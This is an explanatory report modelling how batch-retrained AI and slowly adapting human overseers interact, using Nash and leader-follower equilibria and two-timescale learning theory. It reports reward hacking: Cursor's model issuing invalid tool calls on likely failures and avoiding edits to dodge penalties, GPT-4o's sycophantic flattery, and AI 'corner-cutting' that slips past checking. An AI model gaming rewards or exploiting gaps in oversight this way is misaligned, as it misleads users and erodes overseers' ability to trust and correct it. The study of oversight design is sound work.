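# Two-timescale dynamics between batch-trained AI and slowly adapting human overseers

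## The setting: an AI retrained in batches and an overseer who changes gradually

In a two-timescale system, two things influence each other but change at very different speeds. Human oversight of artificial intelligence takes this form when developers retrain an AI system on records of how people supervised it. The system's behaviour changes in jumps, whenever a new version replaces the old one. The behaviour of the overseer (the person or group who checks, approves, corrects or rates what the system does) tends to change gradually, as trust builds up or a bad surprise reduces it. The overseer's habits shape the records used to train the next version, and that version's behaviour then shapes the overseer's habits.

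Game theory has two main candidates for where such a process settles. In a Nash equilibrium, each side does the best it can against what the other is doing. In a leader-follower equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium, one side chooses in view of how the other will respond, and the other then responds. Either the overseer or the AI can lead, so there are two leader-follower equilibria as well as the Nash one. The amounts of checking and misbehaviour can differ a good deal among the three.

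Which of these outcomes a real pair reaches depends partly on how fast each side adapts and what it learns from. People often conflate these two factors, but a side's speed alone does not make it the leader.

### The deployment loop

In outline, the loop goes like this.

1. Developers deploy a version of the AI.
2. People use it and supervise it, and the developers log which actions they approve, what they correct and how they rate the results.
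3. At some point the developers close the log and train a new version on it, while the old version stays in service.
4. They test the new version and, if it passes, put it in place of the old one.
5. The overseers, whose trust and checking habits have been drifting all the while, start reacting to the new version, and a new log fills up.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's loop for retraining the language model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks, and released the last eight to the public. After a release, it filtered the logged conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and passed a sample to trained annotators. The annotators ranked alternative replies, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases,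 and rewrote bad replies. From the rankings, the team trained a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score a reply. Smaller models predicted what users would do next, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or press the thumbs-up. The team trained the next chat model mainly on the annotators' preferences and used two of the predictions about users to help select its training examples. It then compared the new version with a baseline in a seven-day trial on randomly sampled users. Seven of the eight public versions raised engagement.

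Engagement is a weak form of supervision, because someone who keeps chatting has not checked anything. Annotators do check, and the same training process uses both kinds of record.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows that casual ratings can change a model substantially. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. The update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable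 answers. The trial before launch had raised no alarm because the people who tried the new version liked it.

Users of coding assistants are closer to overseers in the ordinary sense, because they can read the AI's changes and keep or discard them. Records of these interactions are also used for training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users' inputs, outputs and code snippets unless they opted out. Business and enterprise customers remained exempt.

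The makers of the coding tool Cursor have run the loop much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the team collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and then adjusts, tests and ships the model. The paper also gives two examples of what this report calls corner-cutting, meaning shortcuts that work only if nobody catches them. Neither requires a scheming model, only a gap in what was being checked. In the first, the team's software discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Broken commands were therefore never penalised, and the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead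 of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code that the model had not written. The rate of edits fell until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

While the AI changes at each release, its overseers gradually check less, without deciding to on any particular day. Their level of checking is here called scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. The figure is weaker evidence of habit than it looks, because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful overseer would also approve. A change over time is better evidence. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's research, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and that people give the agent more autonomy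 as they gain experience with it.

### What "offline" means here

Reinforcement learning trains a system by making the actions that earn more reward more likely. Usually, the system keeps acting and gathering new experience while it learns. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the offline version as learning the best possible policy from a fixed dataset, without collecting more data.

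Taken literally, the definition does not fit the loop, since every deployment brings in new data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that some people use "batch" as a synonym for "offline", while for others it covers training in rounds with new data gathered in between. The tutorial mentions older labels that distinguish the two, "pure" and "growing" batch learning, and the loop is an example of growing batch learning. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it almost exactly: logs from the old control system train the first policy, the first policy's logs train the second, and so on. When developers can make only a few deployments, perhaps because each new policy needs a safety check first, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls the learning "deployment efficient"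 and places it between the online and offline extremes.

"Offline" here describes a single round of training. While a new version is in training, its behavior doesn't affect overseers, and their reactions to it don't enter the training data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies environments that change in response to the policy in use, likewise treats each retraining on a finite sample as an offline problem, even though the sequence of retrainings as a whole is not offline.

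The log reflects how closely people supervised the old version. If they checked only a tenth of its work, shortcuts in the other nine-tenths look like successes in the data, and training rewards them. By the time the new version is in service, the same people may be checking a fifth of the work, or a twentieth.

### Two clocks

Two quantities are enough to describe the timing. The retraining interval, T, is the time between one deployed version of the AI and the next. The human adaptation time, τ, is the time an overseer takes to close about 63% of the gap between present habits and the habits that would be best against the current AI. The 63% figure comes from assuming that the gap shrinks exponentially, so that a fraction e^(−t/τ) remains after time t, which is 37% after one τ and 5% after three.

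Suppose, for illustration, that τ is two weeks. At Meta's average pace of one version every six weeks, overseers would close 95% of the gap before the next version arrived. In this case the AI is slower, and people have nearly finished reacting to one version when the next replaces it. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, the same overseers would close only about 1.5% of the gap between versions. Here the overseers are slower. The AI could go through dozens of updates before their habits changed much, so they would be reacting to the combined effect of many versions. Theorists call it timescale separation when one side nearly settles before the other moves appreciably.

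Release dates are an imperfect measure of the AI's speed, though, because a version that ships after five hours of data may differ very little from its predecessor, while one that ships after six weeks may differ a lot. Timescale separation depends on how long the AI takes to get close to its best behaviour against the current overseer, which could take one large update or a hundred small ones.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies an algorithm that classifies people who adapt to it. The paper calls the algorithm's owner "proactive" if the owner updates the algorithm more slowly than people adapt, and "reactive" if the owner updates it faster. For example, a spam filter that stays in place for many months gives spammers time to tailor their emails to it. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours, it changes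 before spammers who revise their emails once a week can see how well their last revision worked. The paper divides time into epochs, each made up of one update by the slower side and then a fixed number of updates by the faster side. It also assumes that the slower side judges its updates by the results after the faster side has reacted, which may not be true of an AI trained offline.

The timing in the spam example also applies to oversight, although the roles are reversed: spammers are people trying to get past a machine, whereas in oversight the machine's shortcuts get past people.

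### Drawing the game

Researchers often draw situations like this as multi-agent influence diagrams to make them precise. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the conventions. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for payoffs, with a colour for each player. An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows. In the paper's example, a firm hires through an automated system that receives information about an applicant's education but not about whether the applicant is lazy, so no arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) applies the method to the evaluation of an AI. The AI chooses whether to report its capabilities, and a human then chooses whether to deploy it. The human observes the capabilities directly, but the diagram of the AI's beliefs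 omits the arrow from the capabilities to the human's decision.

The simplest diagram of an overseer and a trained AI has one square for the overseer's scrutiny, one for the AI's corner-cutting, and a diamond for each side's payoff. Arrows run from both squares to both diamonds. No arrow joins the squares, because neither side sees the other's current choice before making its own. One can solve the diagram for a Nash equilibrium, but as Hammond and colleagues point out, game theorists traditionally leave the procedure that produces a solution out of the representation of the game. The arrows show who knows what within one round of play, but not whether one side revises its policy every five hours and the other every few months, or what evidence either side uses to do so.

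*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is a current example of such a game. At each step an AI either acts ("play") or defers ("ask"), while a human simultaneously either trusts or oversees. The human can change the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati use Nash equilibrium as their solution concept, and in their main test the two sides learned to coordinate well, with the AI asking at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. However, the "human" in that test was a second language model, trained in parallel with the first and on the same reward. The test therefore had neither a conflict of interest nor a slow overseer, and they leave tests with real people to future work. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the game to cases in which only the human knows what she values and only the AI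 knows how good its proposed action is.

### The running example

The rest of the argument needs a game small enough to solve by hand, in which the two sides do want different things. Let h be the overseer's scrutiny, from 0 (no checking) to 1 (checking everything), and let a be the AI's corner-cutting, also from 0 to 1. Each side has a cost that it tries to make small:

- Overseer's cost: a(1−h) + ½h²
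- AI's training cost: ½a² − a(1−h)

The term a(1−h) is uncaught corner-cutting, the amount of corner-cutting times the share of work that escapes checking. It adds to the overseer's cost, and the checking itself adds ½h². Each equal increase in checking adds more than the last. Going from no checking to 10% adds 0.005, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.095. The AI's cost is the quantity that training pushes down, and a negative cost is a reward. Uncaught corner-cutting is rewarded, so a(1−h) is subtracted from the AI's cost. The term ½a² stands for whatever makes shortcuts unattractive in training even when nobody catches them, such as the work they spoil. If one adds the two costs, the uncaught corner-cutting cancels and leaves ½h² + ½a², so a gain for one side is not always an equal loss for the other.

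The formulas are invented, and nobody has measured an overseer whose cost of checking is ½h². But they have the same general form, with one number for each side and quadratic costs, as the game people played against a computer in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023).

A side's best response is the choice that minimises its cost when the other side's behaviour is held fixed. The derivative of the overseer's cost with respect to h is h − a, which is zero when h = a, so the overseer's best response is to check more when the AI cuts more corners. The derivative of the AI's cost with respect to a is a − (1−h), which is zero when a = 1−h, so the AI's best response is to cut fewer corners when the overseer checks more. Both costs curve upwards, so these points are minima.

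At the Nash equilibrium both conditions hold at once. Chasnov and colleagues describe it as a point from which neither player has an incentive to deviate. Putting h = a into a = 1−h gives a = 1−a, so h = a = 1/2. The overseer's cost is then 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, and the AI's is 1/8 − 1/4 = −0.125. The overseer has no reason to move to h = 0.6 or h = 0.4 while a stays at 1/2, because either move raises its cost to 0.38.

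When the overseer leads, it forecasts the AI's response to each h it could choose, and in equilibrium the forecast is right. The overseer therefore replaces a with 1−h before minimising its cost, which becomes (1−h)² + ½h². The derivative, −2(1−h) + h, is zero at h = 2/3, and the AI responds with a = 1/3. The overseer's cost is 1/9 + 2/9, or about 0.333, and the AI's is 1/18 − 1/9, or about −0.056.

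If the AI leads, we substitute the overseer's response, h = a, into the AI's cost, which becomes ½a² − a(1−a) = (3/2)a² − a. The derivative is 3a − 1, so the minimum is at a = 1/3, and the overseer responds with h = 1/3. The AI's cost is 1/6 − 1/3 = −0.167 and the overseer's is 2/9 + 1/18 = 0.278. The AI can lead without planning ahead if the training process scores each level of corner-cutting by the AI's cost after overseers have adjusted to it.

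| Equilibrium | Scrutiny (h) | Corner-cutting (a) | Overseer's cost | AI's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Overseer leads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | −0.056 |
| AI leads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.278 | −0.167 |

A leader does not play a best response to the follower's current behaviour. For example, an overseer who leads at h = 2/3 faces an AI with a = 1/3. The best response to that AI is to relax to h = 1/3, which would cut the overseer's cost from 0.333 to 0.278 for as long as the current version stayed in service. But the log would then record laxer checking, and once the developers had retrained the AI to its own best response, a would rise to 2/3 and the overseer's cost to 0.5. The overseer therefore has a reason to stay at h = 2/3 only if they count the cost after retraining.

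The same is true of the AI when it leads at a = 1/3. Against an overseer with h = 1/3, training on the current log alone would push corner-cutting up to 2/3, because that lowers the training cost from −0.167 to −0.222. When the overseer catches up and raises scrutiny to 2/3, the training cost rises to zero.

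## What adaptation speed alone can and cannot change

Neither leader-follower outcome in the running example lasts if each side reacts only to what the other is doing now. Slowness alone does not give the overseer the leader's outcome, because the possible resting points are the same at all speeds. This holds even if the AI adapts in hours and the overseer in months, when the overseer's habits look like a leader's commitment. Speed can, however, determine whether a given resting point is stable and which of several stable points the process reaches.

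A side is a fixed-opponent learner if it improves against the other side's current behaviour as if that behaviour would never change. A single round of offline training is fixed-opponent learning because the overseer behaviour in the log can no longer change. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that people usually justify using single-agent training methods in games by treating the other players as part of the environment. This is correct if the other players are frozen, but not if everyone is learning at once. Overseers are also fixed-opponent learners if they set their scrutiny by how the current version of the AI behaves.

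### Fast and slow variables

Suppose that both sides of the running example learn in this way, each moving towards its best response at a speed proportional to the remaining gap:

- Overseer: dh/dt = r_h(a − h)
- AI: da/dt = r_a(1 − h − a)

Here r_h and r_a are the adaptation rates of the human and the AI, and r_h = 1/τ, where τ is the human adaptation time. The equations also describe gradient descent, in which each side shifts its choice in the direction that lowers its own loss. *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, by Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, uses coupled equations of this kind to model people and machines that learn together. For now, we assume that the AI changes smoothly, without jumps between versions.

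If the AI adapts much faster than the overseer, corner-cutting reaches 1 − h before scrutiny has changed much, whatever the level of scrutiny. After that, a stays close to 1 − h while both variables change at the overseer's pace. Substituting a = 1 − h into the overseer's equation gives dh/dt = r_h(1 − 2h). This is timescale separation, in which the fast variable tracks its best response to the slow one, and the slow variable moves along the curve of those best responses. The tracking is slightly off whenever the ratio of speeds is finite. For example, if the AI adapts 20 times as fast as an overseer who is relaxing scrutiny, corner-cutting is about 0.02 below its best response when scrutiny passes h = 2/3.

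In 1997 Vivek Borkar proved that this picture also holds when every step contains random error. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the conditions. Let x be the fast variable and y the slow one. At step n:

- x changes by α_n·(F(x, y) + noise)
- y changes by β_n·(G(x, y) + noise)

The step sizes α_n and β_n must each sum to infinity, because otherwise a side's steps could shrink too fast for it to reach its destination. Their squares must have finite sums so that the effect of the noise fades. To separate the timescales, β_n/α_n must tend to zero. For example, α_n = 1/n^0.6 and β_n = 1/n meet all three conditions, and their ratio β_n/α_n is about 0.06 after a thousand steps and 0.004 after a million.

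The theorem also requires F and G to vary without sudden jumps, and the noise to average to zero. For every fixed y, the fast variable must have a single stable resting point, λ(y). If x always equals λ(y), the slow variable must have a single resting point, y*, that it approaches from any starting point. Both variables must also stay bounded. The pair then converges to (λ(y*), y*) with probability one. Borkar calls the slow variable "quasi-static" relative to the fast one, and the fast variable "quasi-equilibrated" relative to the slow one.

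Boundedness is often the hardest condition to establish. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a critical prerequisite that researchers widely consider hard to prove. Vidyasagar's *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) derives it from the stability of the underlying equations instead of assuming it. When those equations are linear, the two things to check are that the fast variable settles while the slow one is held fixed, and that the slow one settles once the fast one has caught up. The running example passes both checks. With the AI as the fast side, a approaches its best response at rate r_a, and h then approaches 1/2 at rate 2r_h. The factor of two arises because corner-cutting rises as scrutiny falls, so the overseer's target moves toward h while h moves toward the target.

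The theorem describes a limit that real oversight doesn't reach, because neither overseers nor developers shrink their steps towards zero. It also requires the fast side to settle. If the fast side keeps cycling, then in Borkar's 2024 extension the slow side responds to a long-run average of the fast side's behaviour, and there may be more than one such average.

More importantly, the theorem does not specify G, the rule the slow side follows. It only locates the point on the best-response curve where G is zero. A slow overseer ends up on the line a = 1 − h, but if its rule is to move towards its best response to the current AI, this rule does not direct it to the point on the line where its cost is lowest.

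### Why the resting points do not move

The proof for two fixed-opponent learners takes only a few lines. Let side 1 choose x to lower its cost C₁(x, y), and side 2 choose y to lower C₂(x, y), at positive rates r₁ and r₂:

- dx/dt = −r₁·∂C₁/∂x
- dy/dt = −r₂·∂C₂/∂y

The pair is at rest when both right-hand sides are zero. Because the rates are positive, this happens exactly when ∂C₁/∂x = 0 and ∂C₂/∂y = 0. Neither condition contains a rate, so the resting points are the same for all rates. If each side's cost curves upwards in its own choice, as in the running example, these points are the Nash equilibria.

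A leader satisfies a different condition because it accounts for the follower's reaction. If side 1 leads, ∂C₁/∂x + (∂C₁/∂y)·(dy*/dx) must be zero, where y* is the follower's best response to x. When the overseer leads at h = 2/3, the first term is h − a = 1/3 and the second is (1−h)·(−1) = −1/3, so they cancel. A learner that treats its opponent as fixed responds only to the first term, so it reduces scrutiny however slowly it moves.

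The Nash equilibrium attracts the pair at every ratio of speeds. The Jacobian, the matrix that determines how small displacements grow or shrink, has rows (−r_h, r_h) and (−r_a, −r_a). Its trace, −(r_h + r_a), is always negative and its determinant, 2·r_h·r_a, is always positive, which for a two-by-two matrix means that displacements shrink to zero. Because the equations are linear, the pair converges to h = a = 1/2 from any starting point.

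The relative adaptation rates of the AI and its overseers affect how they approach equilibrium. If the rates are within a factor of about 5.8 of each other, the two spiral toward it, with scrutiny and corner-cutting overshooting in turn. With a wider gap, they approach it without spiraling.

Suppose a strict overseer meets a reckless AI, with h = a = 0.9, and τ is two weeks. If the AI is far faster, corner-cutting drops to 0.1 almost at once, which puts the overseer's cost at 0.415. The overseer then starts to relax, and about six days later the pair reaches h = 2/3 and a = 1/3, where the overseer's cost is 0.333, the lowest value anywhere on the line. The overseer keeps relaxing because the best response to a = 1/3 is h = 1/3, and the cost climbs to 0.375 as the pair approaches the Nash equilibrium. The slow overseer therefore stays close to the leader's outcome for only a few days.

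The same thing can happen to a slow AI. If the overseer is far faster and corner-cutting starts near zero, the pair moves up the line h = a. It passes a = 1/3, where the AI's training loss is lowest at −0.167, and ends at a = 1/2, where the loss is −0.125.

### When speed decides whether a point is stable

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and here a difference in speed can make two fixed-opponent learners settle at a leader-follower point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Let h now minimise and a maximise the same function, f = −½h² + 2ha − ½a², where h and a can be any numbers instead of shares. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use an example of the same form. The two sides move as follows:

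- dh/dt = r_h(h − 2a)
- da/dt = r_a(2h − a)

The only resting point is the origin, h = a = 0. The Jacobian's determinant, 3·r_h·r_a, is positive, so stability depends on its trace, r_h − r_a. The origin is therefore stable only if a adapts faster than h. If the rates are equal, the pair circles the origin forever, and if h is faster, the pair spirals outwards.

The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because if a stays at zero, f is −½h², and the minimising side can lower it by moving h in either direction. But the origin is a leader-follower equilibrium with h leading. The follower's best response is a = 2h, which makes f equal to (3/2)h², with its minimum at h = 0. When a is fast, it responds quickly to any drift in h, so the drift raises f and h moves back toward zero. When a is slow, h can diverge from zero before a responds.

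This is consistent with the proof that rates don't move resting points, since the origin is at rest whatever the rates. In a zero-sum game, a leader-follower point is also a resting point for fixed-opponent learners because the leader's extra term vanishes there. That term is ∂f/∂a multiplied by the slope of the follower's response. The follower is maximising the same f, so ∂f/∂a is zero wherever the follower is at its best response, and the leader's condition becomes the same as the fixed-opponent one.

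Leading then differs from not leading only in the curvature of f at the origin. When h changes and a is held fixed, the second derivative of f is −1, so the origin is a maximum and the minimising side can lower f by moving away from it. Along the follower's response curve, the second derivative is 3, so the origin is a minimum. When h adapts slowly and a adapts quickly, they move along this curve.

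Jin and colleagues proved a general version using local minimax points, which are optimal for a leader and a follower who can each change their choices only slightly. As the follower's speed relative to the leader's goes to infinity, the stable points of gradient learning become exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the follower's second derivative is zero in some direction. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that in these cases, ordinary two-timescale gradient learning avoids some local minimax points.

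The ratio of learning speeds can be finite. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, showed that every sufficiently regular leader-follower point of a zero-sum game is stable beyond some finite ratio, and how to compute that ratio. It is 1 in the example above. Stable points that are not leader-follower equilibria each become unstable beyond some finite ratio. Strict Nash equilibria, which in zero-sum games are also leader-follower points, are stable at every ratio. Sometimes the speeds don't need to differ at all. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give a zero-sum game in which equally fast learners settle at leader-follower points that are not Nash equilibria.

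Oversight is usually not a zero-sum game between overseer and AI, which limits how much these results matter for it. Both lose when a shortcut spoils the work, and only the overseer bears the burden of checking. In the running example, the overseer's extra term at the Nash equilibrium is −1/2, so the exception does not apply.

A small change to the costs makes the difference plain. Subtract ½a² from the overseer's cost and ½h² from the AI's. The two costs now add up to zero:

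- Overseer's cost: a(1−h) + ½h² − ½a²
- AI's training cost: ½a² − a(1−h) − ½h²

Each side's new term depends only on the other side's choice, so it drops out when a side differentiates its cost with respect to its own choice. The learning equations are therefore the same as before at any pair of rates, but the leader-follower equilibria change. If the overseer leads in the new game, substituting a = 1 − h gives it a cost of ½(1−h)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1/2. If the AI leads, its cost becomes a² − a, which is lowest at a = 1/2. All three equilibria now coincide at a = h = 1/2.

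Two fixed-opponent learners would therefore follow the same path in both games, even though leading benefits the leader in only one of them. No choice of speeds could make them find the leader's outcome in general, because that outcome depends on how each side's cost varies with the other's behaviour, which they never take into account.

### When speed chooses among several equilibria

The running example has a single Nash equilibrium because the two best-response lines slope in opposite directions. In games where the best responses cross several times, adaptation speed can influence which equilibrium the pair reaches. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found a case in which the slower side tends to do better. The name plays on the Red Queen effect, the idea that species in an arms race must evolve quickly just to keep up.

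Their model concerns two species that benefit from each other but would each rather have the other bear the cost. Members of each species are either generous or selfish. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, reproduce the payoffs with a benefit of 2, which arises if at least one partner is generous, and a cost of 1, which generous partners share:

| Payoffs (species 1, species 2) | Species 2 generous | Species 2 selfish |
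|---|---|---|
| Species 1 generous | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Species 1 selfish | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Within each species, the type with the higher payoff spreads at a speed proportional to its advantage and to that species' evolutionary rate. If g is the generous share of the other species, the payoff is 1 + g/2 for being generous and 2g for being selfish. In the two stable outcomes, both Nash equilibria, one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. The payoffs are equal at g = 2/3, so the state in which both species are two-thirds generous is also a fixed point, but it is unstable. Gokhale and Traulsen note that neither the position nor the stability of these points depends on the evolutionary rates.

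The rates do affect which starting points lead to which outcome. If both species start less than two-thirds generous, generous individuals do better in both. The faster species becomes generous first, and the slower one can then turn selfish. If both start more than two-thirds generous, selfish individuals do better, and the faster species becomes selfish first. If one starts above two-thirds and the other below, the one above ends up generous whatever the speeds.

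If all starting mixtures are equally likely, 4/9 of them have both species below two-thirds and only 1/9 have both above. The remaining 4/9 split evenly between the two outcomes. A species that hardly changes while the other adapts gets its preferred outcome from the first 4/9 and half of the remaining 4/9, which is two-thirds of the starting points. If both adapt at the same rate, each gets its preferred outcome from half of them. The slower species also gains substantially in Gokhale and Traulsen's simulation, where it evolves at an eighth of the other's rate.

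In a companion chapter with the same main title, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) explain the advantage as a form of commitment. A species that evolves slowly can't change its behavior quickly, which lets it commit to threats. The slower species can end up with the outcome a leader would choose, in which it is selfish and the other species is generous. But that outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Slow evolution makes it easier to reach without creating a new resting point.

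A comparable situation in oversight would be a chore that either side could do, such as testing the AI's code, where each side gains by leaving it to the other but loses most if nobody does it. If the payoffs are the same as for the species and the AI adapts faster than the overseer, the outcome depends on how much each side tests at first. If neither does much testing, the AI learns to test before the overseer changes habits, and the overseer never has to take over. If both test nearly everything, the AI learns to stop, and the overseer is left with the job.

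The advantage depends heavily on the payoffs. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) uses k for the payoff to each species when both are generous, which is 1.5 in the table. It reports Bergstrom and Lachmann's condition that the slower species has the larger set of favourable starting points if k is above 1 and the smaller set if k is below 1. The calculation above gives the same threshold, because a nearly motionless species reaches its favoured outcome from a share 1/(3−k) of the starting points, which is two-thirds at k = 1.5, one-half at k = 1 and one-third at k = 0.

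Group size also affects whether faster adaptation is an advantage. When Gokhale and Traulsen let 20 individuals interact at a time instead of two, the unstable resting point moved from two-thirds generous to 6.3% generous, and the faster species had the advantage. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards or unequal payoffs can also reverse which species has the advantage.

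An initial advantage doesn't necessarily last, either. Veller and colleagues added random mutations, which occasionally move the species from one equilibrium to the other, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. They also distinguished between evolving faster through shorter generations and evolving faster through stronger responses to differences in payoff. At k = 1.5, the slower species had the short-run advantage on either measure. In the long run, with rare mutations, generation length had no effect, and the species that responded more strongly did better. The nearest equivalents in AI training are how often developers release a version and how far each version moves towards the behaviour rewarded in the last log. The comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to judge an AI's bargaining position by its release schedule.

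## What makes the slower side a leader

A slow overseer becomes a leader by judging each change in scrutiny by how the AI behaves after adapting to it. A learner that does this is outcome-based, whereas a fixed-opponent learner judges the same change against the AI's behavior before it adapted. Slowness helps because it gives the AI time to adapt before the overseer judges the change, but a slow overseer can still judge too early.

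### Partial and total derivatives

When an overseer checks slightly more, the extra checking changes the overseer's cost at once, and the AI's response changes it again later. Let C be the overseer's cost and a*(h) the AI's best response to scrutiny h. The total derivative adds the two effects:

dC/dh = ∂C/∂h + (∂C/∂a)·(da*/dh)

A fixed-opponent learner uses only the first term, the partial derivative. In the running example C is a(1−h) + ½h², which gives:

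- ∂C/∂h = h − a. Extra checking costs effort at the rate h and catches shortcuts at the rate a.
- ∂C/∂a = 1 − h. Extra corner-cutting hurts the overseer only in the share of work that escapes checking.
- da*/dh = −1. The AI's best response is 1 − h, so corner-cutting eventually falls by as much as scrutiny rises.

The slope of −1 comes from the ½a² penalty on shortcuts in the AI's training. If the penalty were ten times as steep, 5a², the AI's best response would be (1−h)/10 and the slope only −1/10. Extra scrutiny would then hardly reduce its use of shortcuts, and the overseer would gain little by leading.

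With the original costs, the total derivative is (h − a) − (1 − h). At the Nash equilibrium, where h = a = 1/2, it equals −1/2, so an outcome-based learner has a reason to check more.

Suppose the overseer raises scrutiny h from 0.5 to 0.6. Until the developers retrain the AI, corner-cutting stays at 0.5, and the overseer's cost rises from 0.375 to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.38. Once a new version has adapted, corner-cutting falls to 0.4 and the cost to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.34. An overseer who reviews the change before the new version is released will conclude that the extra checking was a waste and return to 0.5. One who reviews it afterwards will keep the change and try a further increase. Increases stop lowering the cost at h = 2/3, where the direct rise in cost from more scrutiny equals the reduction from the AI's adaptation.

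The change raises the overseer's loss by only 0.005 before the release and lowers it by 0.035 afterward, so the reduction offsets the increase once the new version has been in service for a seventh of the time the overseer waited for it. After a six-week wait, that takes six days.

Measuring the cost is harder because it includes shortcuts that nobody caught. Overseers can estimate it by choosing at random what to check. The rate of shortcuts in the checked work estimates a, which they can use to calculate a(1−h). Counting catches would mislead them because the count is proportional to a × h, which rises from 0.25 to 0.30 when scrutiny increases and then falls to 0.24 after retraining. The AI would seem to have got worse and then returned to about where it started, although the rate of uncaught shortcuts has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16.

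The same reasoning applies when the AI is the slower side. While overseers still check half the work, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the training loss from −0.125 to −0.12. Once they have relaxed to h = 0.4, the loss is −0.16. A training process that scored the AI only after overseers had relaxed would keep the lower a and continue down to a = 1/3.

### Seeing only part of the response

Many overseers will fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the fraction of the AI's response that the overseer takes into account. The second effect shrinks to −ρ(1−h), and the overseer stops adjusting when h − a = ρ(1−h). The AI does respond in full in the end, so a = 1 − h at the resting point. Substituting this gives

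h = (1+ρ)/(2+ρ)

| Share of response seen (ρ) | Scrutiny (h) | Corner-cutting (a) | Overseer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In this game, an overseer who foresees only half of the AI's response still gets 84% of the benefit of leading, because the loss function is nearly flat around its minimum.

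An overseer can miss part of the AI's response by reviewing a change too soon. If the AI closes its gap exponentially, an overseer who reviews each change after one AI adaptation time sees 63% of the response and settles at h = 0.62. With batch retraining, the overseer sees no response until the developers release a version trained on the new habits. Old data can weaken the response of that version too. If the developers pool the new log with nine older ones of the same size, the first retraining produces a tenth of the full response.

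In economics, a conjectural variation is a belief about how a rival will react. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, also considers the case in which each side takes the other's reaction into account and predicts it correctly. In the running example, this happens at about h = 0.55 and a = 0.28, where each side expects the other to move about 0.62 units for every unit it moves itself. Corner-cutting falls when scrutiny rises, and scrutiny rises when corner-cutting does. The overseer's cost is 0.276 and the AI's is −0.085, so this outcome differs from the Nash equilibrium and from both leader-follower equilibria.

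### Learning rules that reach the leader's outcome

Fiez and colleagues turned the total derivative into a learning rule. At each step, the leader moves against its total derivative with step size γ₁, and the follower moves against its partial derivative with step size γ₂. Both derivatives may contain random error. The step sizes meet the conditions of Borkar's theorem, and γ₁/γ₂ tends to zero, which makes the leader the slower side. The leader updates as if the follower had already reached its best response, which is nearly true when the follower is fast enough.

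If Borkar's other conditions also hold, the leader and follower converge with probability one to the leader's only resting point on the follower's best-response curve. If those conditions hold only near a leader-follower equilibrium, the two converge to that equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

The equilibrium in these results is local. The total derivative of the leader's cost is zero there, and the cost curves upwards along the follower's responses, so no small change would help the leader, though a large one might. For example, an overseer might settle on a level of spot checks where slightly more checking wouldn't help, even if full review would.

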